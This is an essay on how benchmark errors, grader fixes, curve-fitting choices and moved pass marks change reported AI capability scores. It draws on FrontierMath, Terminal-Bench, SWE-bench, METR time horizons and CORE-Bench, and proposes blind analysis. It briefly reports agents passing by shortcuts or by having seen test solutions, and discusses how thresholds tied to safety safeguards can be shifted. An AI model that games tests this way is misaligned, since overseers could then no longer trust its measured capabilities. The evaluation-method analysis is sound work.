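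Epoch AI had underestimated the number of errors in FrontierMath. In an earlier analysis, it knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of problems, allowed for 10% to be cautious, and concluded that about 20% of the problems were probably out of reach for models at the time. On May 11, 2026, it announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. When the human review ended in June, the figure was 42%.

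An error of this kind can cause a correct solution to be marked wrong. In one public problem with a misstated question, several models had been giving the right answer to the question as written. In Tier 4, 19 of the 50 problems needed correction or removal, so a model that solved all the sound problems and none of the faulty ones would have scored 62%. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the corrected Tier 4. A reader who compared that with an older model's score on the first version would mistake some of the effect of the corrections for an improvement in the models.

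For Terminal-Bench, 11 of the 28 faulty tasks came from an audit by Z.ai, a company that develops models, and five came from other public reports. Buchanan and colleagues' audit found 14, and two tasks appeared in more than one source. The most common fault was a mismatch between the instructions and the tests. In one database task, the tests required the agent to leave the database file unchanged to the last byte, but this wasn't in the instructions. Other tasks had stopped working because software packages or websites had changed, or had limits on time, memory or processors that were too tight. The maintainers raised those limits until the reference solution had about one and a half times what it needed, so part of the rise in scores came from the higher limits.

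The repairs mostly helped the stronger agents, whose ability the faults had been hiding. Terminal-Bench (2026) reports the largest gain as 12.1%, for Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code. That is about 11 more tasks out of 89, and the agent climbed three places. The two weakest agents scored slightly lower than before. Buchanan and colleagues point out that 19 of the 28 repaired tasks were hard, so repairing them made little difference to agents that would rarely have solved them anyway.

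### Filtering instead of repairing

Repairing tasks takes expert time, so a tester may prefer to drop every task that looks faulty. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to audit 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent reported major issues in 25.7% of the tasks. Dropping the tasks with issues raised average performance by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, and changed some rankings.

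Some of the dropped tasks were probably sound. When people checked 56 of the major findings from a range of benchmarks, they fully agreed with 73% and at least partly agreed with 91%. The AI workflow that Buchanan and colleagues used on Terminal-Bench had a similar weakness, since only 57% of the tasks it flagged were in the final set of repairs. If an auditor wrongly flags hard tasks more often than easy ones, filtering will raise scores without making the test more accurate.

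The tester also has to decide how serious an issue must be to justify dropping a task. The average score on DABStep, a data-analysis benchmark, rose by about 12.8 points when Wang and colleagues dropped tasks with major or minor issues, but by only several points when they dropped just those with major issues. Either cut-off is defensible, so a developer who tries both can choose the size of the increase.

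SWE-bench Verified is itself a filtered version of the original SWE-bench. In 2024, software engineers reviewed 1,699 of the original problems, with three engineers per problem, and kept 500. Most of the faults that OpenAI found two years later were tests that rejected good solutions. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required particular implementation details, such as a function name that wasn't in the problem description. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that the description didn't specify.

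OpenAI chose the 138 tasks because o3 did not consistently solve them in 64 runs. This was an efficient way to find tests that are too strict, but it would mostly miss tests that are too lenient. The 59.4% figure applies only to those 138 tasks. The faulty tasks, about 82 of them, make up 16.4% of the 500 in the whole benchmark, and the other 362 tasks could contain more.

If OpenAI had dropped those 82 tasks, a model that had passed 400 of the 500 would have gone from 80% to 95.7%, assuming it had failed all 82. But GPT-5.2 had passed 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, apparently because it had seen some of the solutions in training. If the hypothetical model had also passed 31 of the 82, its new score would have been 88.3%. So the size of the increase would depend partly on how much of the benchmark each model had already seen. OpenAI found signs of such exposure in every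 leading model it tested, and repairing the tests wouldn't have removed the problem.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then later audited it. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks to be broken (27.4%), while a separate group of engineers flagged 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Some of these faults raise scores. The engineers' most common complaint, affecting 9.4% of the benchmark, was that the tests covered too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. This may help explain how leading models reached 80.3% despite the broken tasks. Dropping all the broken tasks could lower a model's score if it had passed a larger share of them than of the sound tasks.

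### Stable rankings and absolute thresholds

After a revision, maintainers often report that the rankings hardly changed. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation. If d is the number of places each agent moves and n is the number of agents, then without ties:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

For 19 agents and a correlation of 0.958, the squared changes in rank add up to about 48. One agent moving three places accounts for nine of that total, so most agents moved very little. This is good evidence that the old Terminal-Bench was adequate for choosing between agents with clearly different scores.

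But the formula uses only the order of the agents' scores. If every score had risen by 30 points, the correlation would have been 1. Such a rise wouldn't matter to someone choosing the best coding agent, but it would matter to someone who has to act when a score reaches a fixed level.

Suppose a company has promised extra safeguards for any model that passes 50% of a set of hacking tasks, but 16% of the tasks are impossible to pass because their tests are faulty. Only 84% of the tasks are sound, so a model must pass about 59.5% of them to score 50% overall. A model that passes 55% of the sound tasks would score 46% and avoid the safeguards. If the faulty tests were repaired, it would score 55% and need the safeguards, even if every other model's score rose in proportion and the ranking stayed the same.

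This matters because developers use capability scores in safety decisions. OpenAI tracks software engineering ability under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities, and acknowledges that flawed tests can misrepresent the case for a system's safety. Knowing which of two models is more capable isn't enough to tell whether either is safe to release.

### From pass rates to a time horizon

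Most benchmarks report a simple average, but METR's time horizon depends on a statistical model, which gives the analyst more to choose. METR assumes that a model's chance of success depends on the length of the task in human working time, t, the model's 50% horizon, h, and a slope, β:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

When t equals h, the chance is 50%. A larger β means that success falls more sharply as tasks get longer. The length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time follows from the same two numbers:

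80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

In March 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon at about 12 hours, and its published adjustments imply an 80% time horizon of roughly 70 minutes. These two figures imply a β of about 0.6. The resulting curve gives a 98% chance of success on a one-minute task, 82% on a one-hour task, 66% on a four-hour task and 40% on a 24-hour task.

To find h and β, METR looks for the pair of values that makes the observed passes and failures most probable. In symbols, it maximises:

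sum of w × (S log p + (1 − S) log(1 − p))

Here p is the chance of success that the curve gives for a task, and S is the share of attempts that succeeded. The weight w is one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in the task's family, a group of similar tasks in the suite. Without this weighting, a family of 20 near-duplicates would count as much as 20 unrelated tasks.

### The term METR removed

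Until March 3, 2026, METR multiplied the sum above by 10, subtracted β², and maximised the result. Subtracting β² is a form of regularisation, a penalty meant to stop a model from fitting noise too closely. Here the penalty made every curve flatter than the data justified, and METR describes it as a mistake.

A flatter curve can raise or lower the 50% horizon, depending on where most of the evidence is. Opus 4.6 passed most of the tasks, and the suite has none longer than 30 hours. The data therefore provide good evidence about tasks of a few hours, where the model usually succeeds, but little about the length at which it starts to fail more often than not. The fitted curve has to match the results where data are plentiful, and its slope from there to 50% depends on the analyst's method.

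Suppose, as an illustration, that the data fix the success rate at 70% for three-hour tasks. The curve then reaches 50% at 12.3 hours if β is 0.60, and at 15.3 hours if β is 0.52, because it falls more slowly. Correcting the slope from 0.52 to 0.60 lowers the 50% horizon by about 20%. It also raises the 80% horizon from 64 to 73 minutes, because the steeper curve is higher on short tasks. METR found the same pattern when it removed the penalty. Recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 20%, and the 80% horizons generally rose. For weak models, which fail most tasks, the evidence comes from tasks beyond the 50% point, so the penalty had tended to make their 50% horizons too low.

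METR kept the same tasks, attempts and verdicts throughout. The correction was larger than many of the differences between successive models reported in launch announcements.

### Other defensible curves

The formula without the penalty also has oddities. It predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, but language models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial. A few such failures flatten the fitted curve, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. To show how strong this effect is, METR changed every Opus 4.6 failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes into a success. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results were now strictly better.

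METR then tried several alternatives. One gave every model the same slope. Another capped the chance of success at 99.5%, to allow for occasional slips. Others used differently shaped curves or averaged the success rate over tasks of similar length. For Opus 4.6, estimates from the reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and about 2 for the 80% horizon. Most gave a lower 50% horizon than the standard method, by as much as 35% for recent models.

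METR compared the methods by leaving out one family of tasks at a time, fitting each curve to the rest and checking how well it predicted the missing family. The version with one slope for all models predicted best. It gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes, so an analyst who wanted a lower figure could have justified choosing this version by its predictive accuracy.

About 15% of the suite is public, and an analyst might reasonably exclude those tasks in case a model had trained on them. Excluding them hardly changes most models' horizons but cuts Opus 4.6's by 40%. The difference comes almost entirely from RE-Bench, a group of five AI research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on these tasks, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate.

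Task lengths are also uncertain, since many are based on one person's time or an expert's guess. METR estimates that most individual timings are within a factor of three of the true length. The lengths of the longest tasks are probably overestimated, for the same reason that the best of several scores is usually too high. METR tried to correct for this, but any such correction is largely guesswork.

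| Way of calculating Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon | Result |
|---|---|
| Standard curve, all tasks | 11 h 59 min |
| One slope for all models, all tasks | about 8 h 20 min |
| Standard curve, adjusted for noise in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Standard curve, private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Standard curve, private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min |
| Success capped at 99.5%, private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 h 9 min |

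The highest figure is 2.3 times the lowest, though all of them come from the same attempts. METR warns against relying on the noise-adjusted results and says that reasonable choices generally stay within the published confidence intervals, which often extend a factor of two in each direction. A headline that gives only "12 hours" omits that range. The grading decisions that halved GPT-5.4's estimate are a further source of variation that none of these calculations includes.

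### Time Horizon 1.1

METR had already revised the estimates before it found the penalty. Time Horizon 1.1 expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, mostly because the old versions were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. It also moved from Vivaria, its own test software, to Inspect.

METR re-estimated 14 of the 33 models. Some of the others were no longer available, some needed a different scaffold, and some had been too far behind the leaders to affect the trend. The table below lists several of the changes.

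| Model | Old estimate | Time Horizon 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 min | 3.6 min | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 60 min | +7% |
| o3 | 94 min | 121 min | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 min | 214 min | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 320 min | +11% |

The order of these models stayed the same, but the trend became steeper because the older models' estimated horizons fell and the newer models' rose. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, which means horizons growing 6.9-fold a year instead of 4.6-fold. The two versions would give noticeably different forecasts of when AI will manage month-long projects, but a rank correlation would not show this difference.

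METR attributes most of the change to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. To check the software's effect separately, it ran five models on the old tasks in both Vivaria and Inspect. GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes in Vivaria and 6.0 in Inspect, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 122 minutes in Vivaria and 164 in Inspect. Only GPT-4o and o3 had task scores that differed by a statistically significant amount, and both scored higher in Vivaria. On the new tasks, the three models METR compared had nearly the same horizons in Vivaria and Inspect.

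The new suite improves on the old one because it has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, and the upper limit of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But people had completed only five of those 31 tasks under timed conditions, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates. METR says the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, and calls this a natural result of updating the suite without rigid selection criteria. There is no sign that METR chose tasks to steepen the trend, but it could have limited its discretion by writing down the intended mix of tasks before looking at any model's results.

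### Best effort and repeated attempts

One simpler way for developers to change a headline number is to report the highest score across all effort levels, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra. That added little to Astra's score, but it can add more when the test is small or the levels perform very differently.

A more generous version of the rule counts a task as solved if the model solves it at any level. Suppose a model solves 10 of 48 problems at medium effort and 10 at high effort, with six problems solved at both. Its best single level scores 21%, but the generous rule credits it with 14 problems, or 29%. A customer can choose the best level in advance, but to benefit from the 29% they would have to run both levels and know which answer was right.

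Testers face the same choice when they run each task several times. Buchanan and colleagues report the average result and also pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model has made n attempts at a task and succeeded c times, the standard estimate is:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. A model with two successes in five attempts has an average success rate of 40%, but its pass@3 is 90%, because only one of the ten possible sets of three attempts contains no success.

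Switching between these measures can reverse a ranking. Suppose model A always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, while model B has a 40% chance on every task. A leads 50% to 40% on average score. If the tester counts a task as solved when any of three attempts succeeds (pass@3), B leads 78% to 50%. If all three must succeed, A leads 50% to 6%. A developer selling B can find a good reason to report pass@3, but can't justify a launch table that compares one model's average with another's pass@3.

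### Moving the pass mark

A developer can also keep the test score the same but change the threshold score at which the developer must act. This is harder to notice than a change to the test score, because anyone who reruns the test will still get the published result.

A company can move a pass mark without changing the number. Suppose it has promised extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon of three hours (180 minutes). GPT-5's horizon was 138 minutes in METR's original version, with an interval from 68 to 281, and 214 minutes in Time Horizon 1.1, with an interval from 117 to 480. By the central estimate, GPT-5 is under the mark in the first version and over it in the second. If the lower end of the interval has to reach three hours, GPT-5 is under the mark in both versions, and if only the upper end has to, it is over the mark in both. A policy that says only "a horizon of three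 hours" lets the company decide which of these it meant after it has seen the estimate.

Sometimes a revision to the test seems to justify a new mark. Across the 19 agents that Buchanan and colleagues compared, the best-fitting line was:

new score = 2.1 + 1.04 × old score

A pass threshold of 50% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 would therefore become 54.1% on version 2.1. But that conversion is right only on average, and Opus 4.6 in Claude Code scored more than seven points above what it predicts. For an agent like that, the choice between the old threshold and the converted one might not matter, but an agent that scores 52% on version 2.1 would pass under the old threshold and fail under the converted one.

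Whether the company should convert the mark depends on how it chose it. If it used the score of an older model that had proved safe in use, it should run that model on the corrected test and use the new score as the mark. If it based the mark on an ability, such as solving half of a set of realistic attacks, it has no reason to change the mark after the repair. A model that passes only on the corrected test already had that ability, but the faulty tasks had hidden it.

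## Telling a bug fix from a convenient change

In late November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% on the hardest level of CORE-Bench. By December 3, the same model scored 95%, after the benchmark's maintainers had changed the scaffold, the grading and the list of tasks. They explained each change publicly, and a later audit looked for faults they had missed, so this is a good example for learning to tell bug fixes from convenient changes.

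### Three changes to one score

CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of published scientific papers. At the hardest level, the agent gets a paper's code, data and README file, and has to install the software, run the code and answer questions about the output. Agents' results appear on HAL, the leaderboard whose airline records Liu later audited.

HAL's maintainers described the changes in a post, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. They first ran Opus 4.5 in their standard scaffold, CORE-Agent. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, then told them the model did far better in a scaffold he had built around Claude Code. When they tried this themselves, the score rose to 78%.

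That change was elicitation, since nobody had found a bug in CORE-Agent. The maintainers weren't sure why the gap was so large, but they suggested that Anthropic might have tuned its recent models to work with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which had helped weaker models, held back stronger ones. Claude Code also raised Sonnet 4 from 33% to 47% and Sonnet 4.5 from 44% to 62%, but it lowered Opus 4.1 from 51% to 42%. So 78% is a reasonable measure of what Opus 4.5 could do with a good scaffold, but it isn't comparable with other models' scores with CORE-Agent.

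The maintainers then re-graded the model's answers to eight tasks by hand and marked them all correct. Some of these answers had failed because of a fault in the grader. To allow for rounding and noise, the maintainers had run each paper's code three times and accepted any answer inside a 95% prediction interval, the range where a further run should fall 95% of the time. With three runs, the interval extends about five standard deviations either side of their average, which is generous when the runs differ. But when all three runs gave the same number, the standard deviation was zero and the interval had no width, so the grader failed answers for tiny differences in how computers store decimals. Other answers had failed because the question was ambiguous and the model had interpreted it in a different but valid way.

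Finally, the maintainers removed one task because its dataset was no longer online. The recorded score was 35 out of 45, and the new one was 42 out of 44. These counts don't quite fit the description. The eight re-graded tasks and the two the model still failed account for all ten of its recorded failures, so either the removed task or one of the eight must originally have counted as a pass. A list of changed verdicts, which Liu recommends for any re-grade, would show which.

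Carlini, who proposed the new scaffold and pointed out the grading errors, had announced in March that he was joining Anthropic, the model's developer, for a year (*Career Update*, 2025). HAL's maintainers, based mainly at Princeton University, spent three days checking his results before accepting them. Such a check is much better than a developer re-grading its own model. But the person who proposes corrections also influences where the checkers look, and all the grading errors in the post had lowered the score.

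The maintainers argued that many grading errors appear only when agents become capable. The best agents scored about 20% when the benchmark was new, and few got far enough to give a correct answer in an unexpected form. In the maintainers' view, automatic grading works until scores reach about 80%, and then people have to check the remaining failures. This convincingly explains why the errors were found so late, but not why people should check only the failures.

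The re-grade also raised the model's score from 78% to above 80%, the threshold at which the maintainers had planned to introduce a private set of tasks. In this case, crossing the threshold led only to more testing.

HAL's leaderboard page, *CORE-Bench Hard*, gives Opus 4.5 a score of 77.78% and a second score of 95.5% "w/ manual validation". No other entry has a manually validated score. Sonnet 4.5 remains at 62.2% with the same scaffold, although the same faults may have caused some of its correct answers to be marked wrong.

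### Shortcuts among the passes

In June 2026, several of the same people published a fuller audit, *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). They used language models to search the logs of the leading agents, then read every failure and every flagged run by hand. They checked whether failed runs had actually solved the task, and whether passing runs had reproduced the paper and calculated the answer properly. For every task, they also checked whether an agent could read the answer from a file that came with the paper, without running anything.

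They found errors in 15 of the 45 tasks. Seven had grading errors, four were unsolvable, three had unclear or mistaken questions and one had the wrong reference answer. In 20 tasks, including four of those 15, an agent could get the answer by a shortcut. One task asked for the label of the blue line in a plot, which an agent could guess from the plotting software's default colour order. Another required only counting rows in a data file. Altogether, 31 of the 45 tasks had an error, a shortcut or both.

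The December post mentioned no shortcuts. Opus 4.5 didn't necessarily take a shortcut when a task allowed one, so the 95% may still have been about right. But Carlini and the maintainers examined failures, which were the wrong place to look for this kind of fault.

Nadgir and colleagues removed 16 tasks, edited 15 and added ten to make CORE-Bench v1.1, which has 39 tasks. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code solved 35 of them (89.7%), with a 95% interval from 76% to 96%. The best agent solved all 39, and the next four each scored 97.4%. The maintainers' main conclusion, that leading agents had nearly solved the benchmark, therefore still held after the passing results were checked.

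Their finding about scaffolds held up less well. On v1.1, Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in CORE-Agent, so Claude Code's lead shrank from 36 points to about 8, or three tasks. The newer model Opus 4.6 did better in CORE-Agent (100%) than in Claude Code (92.3%), while GPT-5.4 scored 51.3% in CORE-Agent and 94.9% in OpenAI's Codex. These comparisons aren't exact, because the scaffolds had different time limits and some runs used different reasoning settings. But they suggest that a large gain from a new scaffold on one version of a benchmark may not carry over to the next version or model.

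Nadgir and colleagues also tested whether the high scores held in other fields. They started with 30 tasks written at the same time as the original benchmark and ended with 19 in physics, engineering, economics and computer science. They first checked the tasks using the same procedure as for v1.1, removing 12, editing eight and adding six. They then ran 12 agents, all OpenAI models in Codex, and examined the tasks the agents had failed, which led them to remove five more tasks and re-grade one.

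The agents scored between 84% and 100% on the remaining 19 tasks, so performance seems to carry over to new fields. But the last round of checking could hardly have lowered the scores. An agent that passed 17 of the 19 tasks scored 89%, but it would have scored 71% if the five removed tasks had been counted and it had failed them all. Those five may well have been broken, but the last round included no similar search for broken tasks among those the agents had passed.

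### A scaffold that contained test examples

HAL's maintainers have also corrected a fault that could raise scores. TAU-bench's official code included a "few-shot" scaffold, which shows the model some worked examples before it starts. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) report in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that they spent about $1,000 running it on several models. They then searched the logs and found that the examples file contained tasks from the test itself.

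They excluded all of that scaffold's results from their analysis. On December 8, 2025, five days after the CORE-Bench announcement, a notice on the leaderboard's *TAU-bench Airline* page said that they had removed the scaffold's results there too.

This was a simpler decision than the CORE-Bench re-grade. Anyone can confirm the fault by comparing the example file with the test, without knowing any scores. It affected every model that used the scaffold, and the maintainers removed the results for all of them. They couldn't publish corrected scores, because the saved runs don't show what the models would have done without the examples. The CORE-Bench re-grade required judgments about individual answers, which the maintainers made for only one model.

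### Why valid corrections can add up to a biased score

Suppose a test has 200 tasks and a model truly solves 120 of them, or 60%. The grader misjudges 10% of the good answers and 10% of the bad ones. It fails 12 of the 120 good answers and passes 8 of the 80 bad ones, so it records 108 + 8 = 116 passes. The table shows what happens if a reviewer with perfect judgment corrects some or all of these mistakes.

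| What the reviewer does | Passes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 116 of 200 | 58% |
| Corrects only wrongful failures | 128 of 200 | 64% |
| Corrects only wrongful passes | 108 of 200 | 54% |
| Corrects both | 120 of 200 | 60% |
| Corrects wrongful failures and drops the tasks with wrongful passes | 120 of 192 | 62.5% |

Suppose a grader wrongly fails 12 answers and wrongly passes eight. A reviewer who reads only the failures corrects all 12 but leaves the eight wrongful passes, so the score goes from two points too low to four points too high. An outsider who checked only the corrections would find them all right and miss the remaining error.

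The last row matters because auditors often drop a task when they find that an agent passed it improperly. That makes sense if the task itself is broken. But if the model couldn't have solved the task legitimately, dropping it removes a result that should have been counted as a failure.

In general, let p be the true pass rate and e the grader's error rate, the same for good and bad answers. Then:

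recorded score = p + e(1 − 2p)

score after correcting only wrongful failures = p + e(1 − p)

Correcting only the wrongly graded failures makes the score less accurate if the model truly solves less than two-thirds of the tasks, and more accurate if it solves more. With a 10% grading error rate, a model that truly solves 95% of tasks would have a recorded score of 86%, and correcting the failures alone would raise it to 95.5%. The maintainers' advice to check the last few failures by hand therefore works well for an agent that solves nearly everything. For a model that truly solves 30%, the same correction would move the score from 34% to 37%, further from the true value.

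If two models each truly solve 60% of the tasks and a reviewer corrects the failures of only one, that model would score 64% and the other 58%. The six-point lead would come entirely from the checking.

The reviewer can correct this without reading every pass. In the example, a random quarter of the 116 passes would contain about two wrongful ones, which suggests about eight in total. Subtracting those brings the estimate back to 60%. An estimate from such a small sample would typically be off by two or three points, but not consistently in either direction.

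### Debugging without seeing the result

People check failures more closely because a failing score makes them suspect a mistake. Physicists have the same problem with measurements that look wrong. Klein and Roodman, in *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*, describe a "stopping bias", in which researchers keep finding mistakes until the result agrees with what they expected. Oser (2010), in *Blind Analyses*, gives the example of someone who gets a strange result, fixes a bug and then gets the predicted answer. He asks whether that person would have found the bug if the first result had looked right.

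Four measurements of the speed of light from 1930 to 1940 agreed well with one another but were about 17 km/s off the true value. Klein and Roodman also looked at the history of four quantities in particle physics, including the lifetime of the neutron. The measurements tended to be closer to the averages already published than to the values physicists later settled on. This pattern suggests bias, but Klein and Roodman caution that it doesn't prove it, since experiments that shared a flawed technique could produce the same pattern.

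Their remedy is blind analysis, which hides the result from researchers until they finish the analysis. In a 2015 *Nature* essay, the psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter called for other fields to adopt it. MacCoun explained to Stanford News (2015) that the computer has the real results but displays them with random noise, a systematic shift or scrambled labels. Researchers can then make choices about the analysis without knowing whether those choices help or hurt a hypothesis.

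Christensen, a project scientist at the research-transparency group BITSS, quotes the essay's main rules. The team finishes debugging before it sees the results, and agrees beforehand to publish whatever comes out. It can do more work afterwards but should label that work "post-blind". MacCoun and Perlmutter think these rules have an advantage over a plan fixed in advance, because nobody can list every bug they will find.

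The physicist Frank Dunnington used a simple version in 1932 to measure the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass. He needed to know an angle in his apparatus, so he asked his machinist to make it close to 340 degrees without telling him the exact figure. He measured the angle only after he had finished the rest of the analysis. The particle experiment KTeV did something similar in software:

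displayed result = (+1 or −1) × true result + C

The computer chose the sign and the constant C at random and kept both secret. The constant hid the size of the result. Roodman explains in *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* that the sign kept the team from knowing which way each change to the analysis moved the result.

Blinding has sometimes made a claimed discovery disappear. In the early 1980s, a group reported particles with one-third of an electron's charge. The physicist Luis Alvarez suggested that they repeat the analysis with random numbers they didn't know added to the measured charges. According to Oser, when they subtracted the numbers at the end, the effect was gone.

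An AI tester could use a similar form of blinding when repairing a grader. A colleague would hide the scores and give the engineer a mixture of passed and failed answers, with the verdicts and the model's name removed. The engineer would judge each answer against the task as written, then repair the grader where its verdicts differed. The software could report that a repair had changed 12 verdicts without saying in which direction. The colleague would reveal the score once the engineer was satisfied with the grader. *Flexible Yet Fair*, an article on blinding in experimental psychology, points out that this takes at least two parties, one to hide the outcome and one to analyse the data. If both work for the developer, outsiders have to trust that the engineer didn't see the scores before finishing the repairs.

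Agent transcripts are harder to blind. Klein and Roodman warn that none of their blinding methods, and perhaps no method, works when people accept or reject events by inspecting them one at a time, as people do when they review transcripts. A reader can usually tell whether the agent succeeded, and so knows which way each decision moves the score, even when the overall score and the model's name are hidden.

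Blinding can also fail through carelessness. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) describes a check in which an AI reviewer was supposed to work without knowing the result. The prompt left out every figure but directed the reviewer to two files that contained them, so the review's agreement with an earlier one did not confirm the result.

Some physicists think blinding does more harm than good. Golub (2023), in *Blind analysis in Physics experiments*, argues that the evidence of bias in physics is weak and that blinding can seriously hinder the search for real errors. He points out that KTeV had to reveal the sign early to study its errors properly. He also repeats a physicist's story about a team that concentrated on reducing background noise and missed a signal it could have seen on the first day.

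His objection has some force for AI tests, where an absurd score is often the best sign of a malfunction. GPT-5.4's score of 0.3% on SecEval came from error messages, and an engineer who couldn't see the score might have missed them. MacCoun's answer to a similar worry about clinical trials was to have a separate team monitor the unblinded data. An AI tester could likewise ask someone outside the grading work to flag extreme scores.

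Blinding can also help people find bugs. According to *Data blinding for the nEDM experiment at PSI*, earlier searches for an electric property of the neutron had always found values indistinguishable from zero, so an analysis that reversed the sign would have looked normal. The blinding added a false signal well away from zero, which made a reversed sign noticeable. In an AI test, the colleague could similarly mix in some answers already known to be right or wrong. The engineer's mistakes on them would show whether the new grader is too lenient or too strict.

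Researchers who find a mistake after unblinding can still correct it. *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* (2016) gives the unwritten rule that nothing should change after unblinding unless people would think you stupid not to change it. Oser advises researchers in that position to publish the blind answer, explain the mistake, and report the corrected answer as not blind.

### Questions to ask about a change

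Many testers have already seen the score when they find a fault. Other people can still judge the change by asking several questions, though none is decisive.

The first question is whether the tester can demonstrate the fault from the task's stated purpose, without mentioning the score. A dead link or an interval with no width easily meets this criterion, but "the model deserved more time" doesn't, unless the task's purpose implies a longer limit. A change that doesn't meet it is a new choice about what to measure, and the tester should present it as one. The criterion works poorly when the purpose is vague, and it can't detect one-sided checking, since all 12 corrections in the 200-task example would meet it.

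Another question is whether the tester would have made the same fix if it had moved the score the other way. Nobody can observe this directly, and honest testers will say yes because they believe it, so a tester's record is better evidence than the tester's answer. HAL's maintainers threw out $1,000 worth of TAU-bench results, which suggests that they don't correct only the faults that make models look worse. A developer whose 20 published corrections all raised its own scores would have more to explain.

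It also matters whether anyone checked the passes as carefully as the failures. Nadgir and colleagues examined a task that seemed sound because three runs of a paper's code had given the same answer. After several agents failed it without any apparent mistake, the researchers ran the code twice more and found that the answer varied from run to run. If the agents had happened to get the expected answer, probably nobody would have rerun the code. Finding more wrongful failures than wrongful passes isn't suspicious in itself, though, because a strict grader makes more errors of the first kind.

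A fix should also apply to every model in the comparison. Nadgir and colleagues found that GPT-5.1's accuracy was about 40% higher in one version of Codex than in a later one, where it ran fewer commands and produced a quarter of the output. When they measured how consistent five models were, they ran GPT-5.1 in the older version and the other four in the newer one. They disclosed this, and the newer version probably did work badly with GPT-5.1. But the comparison mixes two scaffolds, and the choice of scaffold for GPT-5.1 depended on a result. When a tester can't apply a fix to every model, the leaderboard should mark which scores include it.

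Readers should be able to see the score before and after the change, as they can for Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench, so that anyone who disagrees with the correction can use the old one. Reporting both scores isn't always possible. For example, the TAU-bench scores had no valid version to report. Even when both scores are available, they don't show whether the tester tried other corrections first.

The last check is whether the change holds up on tasks that played no part in it. In particle physics, if reviewers discover that researchers tuned an analysis to maximise its result, the researchers must discard the data they used for tuning and collect more, according to *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020). The gain from a new scaffold should reappear on held-out tasks. A new grading rule should give the same verdicts as human graders on answers that weren't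 used to write the rule. Higher scores on new tasks wouldn't be enough to justify the rule, because a grader that is too lenient will raise those as well.

### A repair, an abuse and a hard case

*A test of the diffusion model explanation for the worst performance rule*, a psychology study, provides a clear example of a bug fix. An analyst worked on blinded data and fixed an inconsistency in the plan before seeing any results. After unblinding the data, the team found a typo in the code that labelled the stimuli as left or right and hard or easy. Such an error is recognizable without knowing the results, and there is only one way to correct it. The team disclosed the typo and shared the code. Knowing the results could have prompted the team to look for the error, but it couldn't have influenced the correction.

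Nadgir and colleagues' repair of the CORE-Bench intervals is almost as clear. They widened each interval by the default tolerance of a standard numerical library and applied the new rule to every agent on v1.1. Because they took the tolerance from existing software, they didn't have to choose a number that would affect the scores.

Oser describes a case from the 1960s that shows the opposite. Physicists reported that a peak in their data, produced by a particle called the A2, was really two peaks close together. They had been discarding whole runs that didn't show the split. The detector was so complicated that they could always find some reason to reject a run. Each reason may have been true, but they didn't look as hard for reasons to reject the runs that did show a split.

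An AI developer could do the same with network trouble. Suppose a model passes 50 of 100 attempts, and the network was slow during ten of the passes and ten of the failures. If the developer reads only the failures and drops the ten slow ones, the score rises to 50 out of 90, or 56%. Dropping all 20 slow attempts would leave the score at 50%. The 56% is wrong even though the network fault is real and the developer can document every exclusion.

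A bug fix is harder to tell from a convenient change when the task is ambiguous. One CORE-Bench question asks for the p-value of a comparison between groups, but the paper's code produces three different p-values. Another asks for the colour of a line that has different colours in two plots. The wording alone is enough to show that these questions are faulty, but it doesn't determine how to fix them. Nadgir and colleagues accepted all three p-values and both colours. They could also have rewritten the questions and rerun the agents, dropped the tasks, or kept the original answers on the grounds that a careful reader of the paper would know which was meant.

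Each option favours different agents. If all three p-values are equally good answers, accepting only one fails competent agents at random. But if the context points to one of them, accepting all three gives full credit to an agent that didn't understand the paper. People can reasonably disagree about which is the case, and someone who has just read a favoured model's answer will more easily see it as a valid reading.

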